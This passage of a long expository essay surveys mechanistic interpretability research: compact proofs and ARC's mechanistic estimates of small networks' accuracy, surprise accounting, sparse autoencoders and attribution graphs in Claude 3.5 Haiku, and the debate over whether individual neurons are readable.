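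Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. For five objects, the weights of many neurons come from a small set of evenly spaced points, which the rearrangements shuffle among themselves. Their program builds an idealised network with exactly this structure. The idealised network is so symmetrical that checking it on one pair of rearrangements is enough to check all 14,400. The program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the idealised network's lead for the right answer exceeds this limit, the real network must also be right.

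They trained 100 networks. The program proved that 45 of them were at least 95% accurate, and did so about three times as fast as brute force. It proved nothing about roughly half of the networks. A program based on the other team's families of rearrangements proved nothing about any of them.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with vacuous bounds, they found that many did not fit the explanation, for instance because some required neurons were missing. The other team had checked its explanation with interventions, but these gave similar results even on a network for which the explanation could not be true. Wu and colleagues warn, however, that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the fault may lie in how the explanation was turned into a proof. They accept that the families of rearrangements are real and partly explain the network's performance.

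*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended the proofs to networks with MLP layers, which the networks that pick the largest number don't have. It treats the sum over a layer's neurons as an approximation to an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. A researcher can then solve the integral with a formula and use the size of the rectangles to bound the error, without running the layer on every input.

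In all these cases, people had to devise a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could in principle build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof tracks the error from one layer to the next:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is a limit on the distance between the reconstructed and real activations at layer l, Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify a difference, and tₗ is the new error that arises there. With current crosscoders, the errors are too large for a useful bound on a whole model. Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, which a list of separate features doesn't describe. The researchers trained a crosscoder to reduce this overlap in a 33-million-parameter model that writes stories.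 They then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. This preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, is willing to give up the guarantee. In an early ARC note, *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) set out to estimate, rather than prove, how well a network picks the largest of several numbers. ARC now holds that explaining a trained model amounts to producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) explains the proposal using accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

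An estimate is mechanistic if it follows from the model's structure, rather than from running the model on random inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest. ARC has no formal definition of the difference, but its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a model's average output is 0, and the model then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, because nobody has yet found a reason to expect the other inputs to give the same output.

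When making an estimate, researchers can treat small errors as unrelated until someone finds a reason they would combine, instead of assuming the worst. Gross and colleagues suggested roughly this remedy for noise. But an estimate can be wrong, so ARC needs a way to tell good estimates from bad ones.

One of ARC's tests compares a mechanistic estimate with sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network's accuracy is 95%, an estimate from 10,000 random inputs will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if it uses no more computation than those 10,000 runs and its average squared error is no larger than sampling's. ARC averages the error over copies of the network with slightly altered weights, because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck.

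ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can pass this test for every network, given an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the network's size. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. An explanation could pass by stating the answer, so the full version requires good answers to many randomly chosen questions about the network. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

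Sampling is hard to improve on for estimating averages over ordinary inputs, but it is nearly useless for rare events. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe happens on one input in 10¹⁸, and nobody could run enough inputs to measure that. Someone who knew the three conditions and knew they were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total. Knowing this one fact about the mechanism reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about 300 billion.

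### Counting surprise

ARC's other test is surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin carry ten bits. The total for an explanation includes the surprise of anything about the model that had to be checked, plus any surprise that remains about the model's performance given the explanation.

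Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, each right answer is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 20 bits. Then someone proves that the network must get all 20 right if six particular weights are positive, and finds that they are. Each weight could have had either sign, so finding all six positive adds six bits. The right answers are no longer surprising, so the total falls from 20 bits to six. Checking the 20 answers one by one would also leave no surprise about the performance, but those checks would add 20 bits, so the total would stay at 20.

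ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks supplies ten bits. ARC can only roughly estimate this number for a trained network, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights.

### A network with ten weights

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update the same few neurons at each step.

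The smallest one that ARC works through has ten weights and two neurons, and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller. The network is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, but ARC also built a tidier version by hand that is always right, and this version is easier to follow. After the first number, its neurons p and q have the values

p = ReLU(x₀), q = ReLU(−x₀)

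so p − q is always equal to x₀. After the second number, they have the values

p′ = ReLU(x₁ − p + q) = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

q′ = ReLU(p − q − x₁) = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The score for the first position is p′ − q′, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

The trained network works in a similar way, but its weights are less neat. Subtracting its first score from its second gives a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. The set of active neurons divides the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In four of them, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the nearly equal pairs, where the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal too. In those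 regions, a₀ and a₁ match to about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048). The network therefore makes mistakes only in a narrow band of cases, about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, which is close to the error rate ARC measured.

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| the signs of ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four regions | 4 bits |
| that a₀ and a₁ match to one part in 2¹¹, in two regions | 22 bits |
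| Total | 40 bits |

ARC thinks training plausibly did about 40 bits of selection, since it probably had to make a₀ and a₁ match. ARC concludes that it fully understands this network. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise as ARC's estimate, which took a handful of calculations.

ARC would not accept the same kind of explanation for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights contain. By this measure, a correct region-by-region explanation can count as full understanding of a tiny network but as no understanding of a larger one.

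### The network with 432 parameters

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region, and its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling.

The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others store the largest number so far with a different number excluded, minus the latest number. These values are useful because excluding the largest number overall leaves the second-largest as the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand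 that was right 99% of the time, but it needed 22 neurons. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. ARC also did not account for the errors in its approximations, so it had no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

ARC challenged other researchers to produce an accuracy estimate that matched sampling, and readers of the post made some progress on the mechanism. One described the activity of four neurons very closely (R² = 0.992) using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. This reader had not examined most of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position. Martin Keane noticed that, given which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear, so many steps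 can be combined into one matrix. The matrix is different for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Another commenter asked for an accuracy estimate based on deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane's follow-up analysed the matrices in more detail but did not provide one.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method that passes averages, correlations and similar statistics from layer to layer without running the network. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But the method relies on the weights being random, and training can create complicated patterns that it doesn't track. Extending it to trained networks was future work in May. ARC has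 since launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates of random networks.

In these results, describing what neurons do falls far short of explaining how well a network performs. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to fully explain a model with billions of parameters should first be able to easily explain one with a few hundred.

### Simplicity, unification and other virtues

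Proof length, tightness and surprise capture only some of what people value in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science for a longer list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability of the observed data x if the explanation E is right. Simplicity can mean mentioning few things, having a short description, or being the output of a short program, and explanations can rank differently under each definition. A fruitful explanation also predicts data that were not available when it was devised.

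Another virtue is explaining several observations together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this as

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · … · P(xₙ | E)) ]

They call it co-explanation for the data already observed, and unification when they average it over the data the explanation might have to account for. Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of 1/2, but implies that they occur together or not at all. Their joint probability is then 1/2, and the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. The fraction is 1/2 divided by 1/4, which is 2, so the explanation gains one bit from connecting them.

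They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change to an explanation would improve its score, which is log P(x | E) minus its complexity. This is close to ARC's surprise accounting with the sign reversed, because ARC adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains. In compact proofs, the tightness of the bound measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures simplicity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity, so that a computer could search for explanations that are both faithful and simple.

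Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and find the proofs promising because they take account of many explanatory virtues at once. Jaburi co-wrote the paper on rearrangements, so this verdict is not neutral, but it has some independent support. Gross and colleagues developed their explanation on one network and it held for the other 150, which is a modest kind of fruitfulness. However, a bound on one network's accuracy does not measure whether the explanation rests on a principle that would also explain networks doing other tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field as a whole neglects unification and general laws.

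### Good numbers without understanding

ARC accepts that a program could produce an excellent bound or estimate without helping anyone understand the mechanism. The random networks are a clear case, since ARC can estimate their average output very well although they have learned no algorithm that a person could discover. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network may be as big and as incomprehensible as the network, and that an algorithm rather than a person will read it. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but doubts that "interpretability" is the right word.

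People can also understand a mechanism without being able to prove much from it. The explanation that a network attends to the largest number and copies it is easy to follow, but the shorter proofs based on it guarantee accuracies of only about 30% to 70% for networks that are almost always right. The main thing missing from the explanation is an account of why small errors don't add up, which few people would think to ask for.

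Proofs sometimes teach people something. Gross and colleagues found that replacing one table of weights with its average hardly changed the bound, which showed that the last number in the list has little direct effect on the output. But they admit that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

How much the objection matters depends on the behaviour being explained. Someone who wants to know how often a model will do something catastrophic mainly needs a reliable number, whether or not the machine-held explanation behind it counts as understanding. If the question is whether a model memorised the answer "Austin", an estimate of the model's accuracy would help only if a person could find the intermediate step, Texas, in the reasoning behind the estimate.

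## How the choice of units changes the detail required

The length of an explanation of a neural network depends on the units used, much as the simplicity of a rule about numbers depends on notation. In decimal, a whole number is a multiple of ten if its last digit is 0. In binary, the first four multiples of ten are 1010, 10100, 11110 and 101000, and no rule about the last few digits picks them out. Similarly, someone who has a unit that stands for Texas can describe the middle step between Dallas and Austin in one word, while someone who can refer only to neurons or weights may need pages to describe it equally well. We therefore have to choose the units before we can say how many parts an explanation of "Austin" should mention.

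### Why neurons looked unreadable

Neurons seem the natural unit of explanation because the network is built from them. Early studies of InceptionV1, an image classifier, found many neurons that detected recognisable things. Others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Language models looked worse in two results from 2023, which Cammarata recalls in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a larger model's neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

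The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space with a hundred dimensions can hold only a hundred directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction, with a little interference between them. The interference does little harm if only a few features are active at once, and any one sentence involves very few of the features a language model represents.

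Suppose a layer has four neurons and the model needs to track six topics. It could represent each topic by activating a different pair of neurons.

| Topic | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| California | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cars | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| chess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron n₁ responds to Texas, California and cats, and neuron n₂ responds to Texas, cars and rain. A neuron in a later layer favours the word "Austin" and computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), which is 1 for Texas and 0 for every other topic. An explanation in terms of neurons would include what n₁ and n₂ each respond to, and that the later neuron is active when both are. In terms of features, the explanation would be that the later neuron is active when the text is about Texas. The second explanation is only a little shorter here, but it would be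 much shorter if each topic activated fifty neurons and each neuron responded to hundreds of topics.

In the same example, a text about cars in California activates both pairs, so n₁ and n₂ are both 1 and the later neuron responds as if the subject were Texas. The scheme works only if such combinations are rare.

### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers don't know a real model's topics in advance, so they train a sparse autoencoder to look for them. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder calculates how active each of its features is, then uses the features to rebuild h:

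fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The weights wᵢ and the number bᵢ determine when feature i is active. The direction dᵢ, which has length 1, is the pattern of activity that stands for the feature. The number of features, m, is usually much larger than the number of neurons. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

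The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, and the second penalises activity in the features. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy they will give up to have fewer active features.

For a text about Texas in the example, h is (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder whose features were just the four neurons could rebuild this exactly with two features at 1 each, making the second term 2λ. An autoencoder with a direction for Texas, pointing equally along n₁ and n₂, would need a single feature at √2, making the second term about 1.4λ. The same holds for the other topics, so training favours features for the six topics over features for the four neurons.

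The loss does not measure whether people can name the features or whether the model uses them. Researchers hope that the patterns that describe the activations compactly are also the ones the model computes with, but they have to test separately whether this is true.

### The Dallas example in features

Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features. It approximates the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point. Its loss is again a reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, but the penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it comes closer to counting the active features. On average, about 235 features are active at each token.

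Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all the later MLP blocks, which shortens explanations. For a prompt that begins "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produces a chain of seven features that all stand for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaces this chain with features in the first layer. For one prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the per-layer version. Ameisen and colleagues admit that the shorter account may be less faithful. In the per-layer account, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer, and if the model does this, the cross-layer version hides it.

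The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on one another. The strength of a connection is the activity of the first feature multiplied by a weight. With the attention patterns held fixed, the connections into a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can calculate what share of it came from each source. To find the features that matter most, they ignore the signs of the connections, put the shares in a matrix A, and add up the influence along paths of every length:

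B = A + A² + A³ + …

Pruning keeps the features with the most influence on the output. If the Dallas feature supplied half of the input to the Texas feature, and the Texas feature supplied two-fifths of the input to the answer "Austin", that path would add 0.2 to the Dallas feature's influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues report results for four pruning settings on a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

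| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Increasing the graph from 27 nodes to 55 raises the score by 0.12, while increasing it from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. Even a 55-node graph is hard to understand until the researchers sort its nodes into groups. The groups in the Dallas graph include "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

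The graph describes the transcoder, so Lindsey and colleagues had to test it on Claude itself. They fixed the groups and labels before measuring any effects, which made wishful interpretation less likely. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but had little effect on the Texas features. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

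The swap that produced "Sacramento" used California features from a second graph, made from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some required activating the swapped-in features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

Some of these checks could not have failed, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer during an intervention, which forces any effects before that layer to agree with the graph. The changes in the model's answers are much better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues give them the most weight. They show that the answer depends on activity that encodes the state, which was the point in dispute between memorisation and two-step inference, but not that these groups of features are the only good way to describe that activity.

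### What the graph leaves out

The transcoder imitated Claude 3.5 Haiku with a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. Correction terms make up the difference and appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. The main steps were still visible in the Dallas graph. In another case, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that had been garbled with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

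The fixed attention patterns leave a different gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but it left out the interesting part, which was how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to add these to the graph. This makes explanations longer, because attention depends on pairs of features, one at each of the two positions, and the number of possible causes therefore grows with the square of the number of features.

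Graphs normally show only active features, but an inactive feature can be the reason for an answer. For instance, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made something up can require knowing why those features were inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that their published cases are a biased sample of the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The new units made a short, useful account of the Dallas answer possible, but the researchers write that the model's mechanisms can apparently "only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

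### Sparse autoencoders in practice

A researcher who wants more coverage can train a larger dictionary of features, but this changes the units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts that call for the word, and larger transcoders had narrower features. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases that a more specific feature covers, so it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

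This makes it doubtful that a dictionary simply lists the concepts a model has. The dictionary's size and sparsity penalty help determine where one concept stops and the next begins. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual summary scores are often similar to those for trained networks.

Dictionaries also lose information. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated how much worse a language model performs when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations at one layer. The model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit would require replacing activations at several layers. Published scores made the loss look small because they treated all drops in performance alike, although the last small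 improvements in a good model are by far the hardest to achieve. Nanda replied that converting performance into computation is difficult, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate sparse autoencoders. The estimates are more than two years old, but the point about scores still applies.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind judged sparse autoencoders by their usefulness instead. In March 2025 it reported a test of how well classifiers detected harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. A simple linear probe on the model's raw activations did almost perfectly. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations also did clearly worse on them, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some relevant information. The team gave sparse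 autoencoders a lower priority after this.

The test was fair for a monitor, but it favoured the probe because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that a dictionary is most useful before anyone has a hypothesis, and that forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest step. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features in this way to find what had changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training. Someone who can already name the concept that matters usually needs one direction in the activations, and training a dictionary of thirty million features to find it takes much more work than necessary.

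### Cammarata's case for neurons

If neurons are readable, researchers can do without a second network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assumed otherwise, writing that the variables that matter in a network are generally not its neurons, and that researchers have to posit and discover those variables as physicists do subatomic particles. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and helped to create the early evidence for superposition, now thinks the field misread that evidence.

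Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination back out, and knows of no other published example. The famous cat-and-car neuron may also have detected only one thing. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata argues that it detected a V shape common to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

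Cammarata attributes most of the difficulty of interpreting neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to the model's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron as superposition would suggest.

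The essay's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think that two unrelated things shared it by chance. Under superposition, the things that share a neuron don't have to be related, whereas under Cammarata's account a series of related steps should connect them.

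A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron may do a different job in each case. Each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Roughly another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

### How thresholds affect the count

This 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things in different models, so they don't show that neurons have become fifty times more readable. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activations on samples of text. A neuron counted as interpretable only if the predictions were close enough. The 90% comes from preliminary audits of how many jobs a pole has. A neuron could easily have one main job and still have activations that are hard to predict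 from a sentence about it.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends heavily on thresholds, such as how weak an activation can be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron, for instance, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure also depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether the same idiom in two languages is one job or two. In small samples that included only strong activations, the share of neurons that weren't arbitrary mixtures was nearer 97%. Cammarata considered leaving the number out, but early reviewers felt lost without one. The figure is best read as an estimate that most neurons in this model are not random mixtures, with little weight on the exact percentage.

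Researchers can get better evidence by looking at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was involved in answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

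In Goodfire's own follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes", or distinct uses. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model they studied, most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

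Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, and could write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The accuracy test was relatively easy because it compared activating passages with random text. A description that only mentioned ships would separate most passages about the Titanic from random text, but not from passages about other ships. Simulating the neuron token by token was a harder test. When they replaced a neuron's activations with simulated ones, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. That result applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

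They justify focusing on strong activations by showing that the weak ones contribute little. When they deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. They deleted nothing from one shared block, which handles every token. In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that when this block is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons rather than about 8%.

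The reply also converts the shares into neuron counts. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder uses about 235 features per token. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the transcoder is a much less accurate substitute. Even so, an explanation in readable neurons could be hundreds of times longer than one in features. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% figure itself, but planned to.

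Other critics doubt that readable neurons bring researchers much closer to understanding models. The news report on the essay relays replies from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer. The 432-parameter network that ARC studied has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

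In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Whether neurons look clean depends on the text researchers use to study them, and ordinary text may not reveal a job that a neuron performs only in rare circumstances.

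Superposition could also occur in only one part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference between overlapping features would cause too much noise and correcting it would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer working components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If this is right, researchers may be able to interpret the neurons directly but still need other units to describe what passes between them.

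### New words for machine concepts

Features and neurons both need labels, and nearly all the labels are ordinary words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this is a mistake, because people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron", because its activity tracked whether text was positive or negative. The label suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new word, which they write as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", would remind people that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

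New words could also make explanations shorter. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". Useful words are neither so specific that people rarely need them nor so general that they convey nothing. Hewitt and colleagues apply the same standard to interpretability, and think complete circuit maps are too specific and tests of behaviour too general. They also note that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand it well.

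In one experiment, researchers taught a language model new words. They left its weights unchanged and trained only the lists of numbers that represent the new words, using examples of preferred and rejected responses. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another let them ask for more varied answers. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good response, and the answers it produced gave some idea of what that notion was. These demonstrations were small and mostly showed that new words can help control a model. The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess, where researchers extracted unfamiliar strategies from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

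The chess result weakly supports what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms behind a network's ability to generalise. They think mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if the conjecture is false. The support is weak because the conjecture is about everything that networks learn, and the result shows only that four world-class players learned some of one program's concepts. The chess researchers had also deliberately picked concepts they expected to be teachable.

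A more radical objection is that labels describe the explainer's concepts rather than the model's. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that features and circuits become understandable only because researchers impose categories on them, which people then mistake for the model's own. They contrast this with a simple scoring rule for patients with chest pain, which a nurse can explain using the same categories as the rule itself. The rule gives one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and half a point for being over 65. A patient who reaches two points sees a specialist the same day. If a patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points and the troponin result comes back high, the nurse knows that the score will be 2.5.

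Nobody can be sure that a language model's features are labelled correctly. Ameisen and colleagues found clear cases of mislabelling even in two-digit addition, where they could check a feature on every possible sum. They had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, based only on examples of text. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so it responds to 36 + 59 but not to 37 + 58, although both sums end in 5. The researchers expect mislabelling to be a much worse problem for features related to something vague, like refusing requests.

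Interventions address part of the objection. Replacing the features labelled "Texas" with those labelled "California" makes the model answer "Sacramento", which would be unlikely if "Texas" were just a name that researchers had imposed. But a successful swap doesn't show that the label is complete. One of the features in the Texas group responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas. That legal focus doesn't affect the answer to the question about Dallas, but it might determine the model's answer to another prompt.

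### The cost of definitions

Better units can reduce the detail an explanation needs. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. Treating the features as one unit therefore lost nothing relevant. This is another case of Woodward's conditional irrelevance, and a unit that meets the condition shortens an explanation without hiding any cause of the behaviour.

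In other cases the new units only move the detail into their own definitions. The account of the four-neuron layer became shorter because it relied on six directions, each defined by four numbers. The Dallas diagram fits on a page because it draws on a dictionary of 30 million features, each with its own long lists of weights. If the dictionary counts as part of the explanation, a list of the neurons active on that one prompt would have been far shorter. The dictionary is worthwhile because researchers can reuse it on other prompts, which they can't do with the list. Ameisen and colleagues defend the cost of training it on these grounds.

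Feature definitions can be reused safely only if they stay accurate in new cases. Someone who reads "Texas" in a diagram relies on the label rather than the weights behind it, and the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 shows that a label can fit one example but not the next. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model itself, so they can't be artefacts of a second network's training. But someone still has to describe what each neuron does, and an explanation would have to mention many more neurons than features.

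A short explanation also doesn't always help people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who regard explanation as a kind of compression, point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. A set of units could allow very short explanations whose terms each take a page to define.

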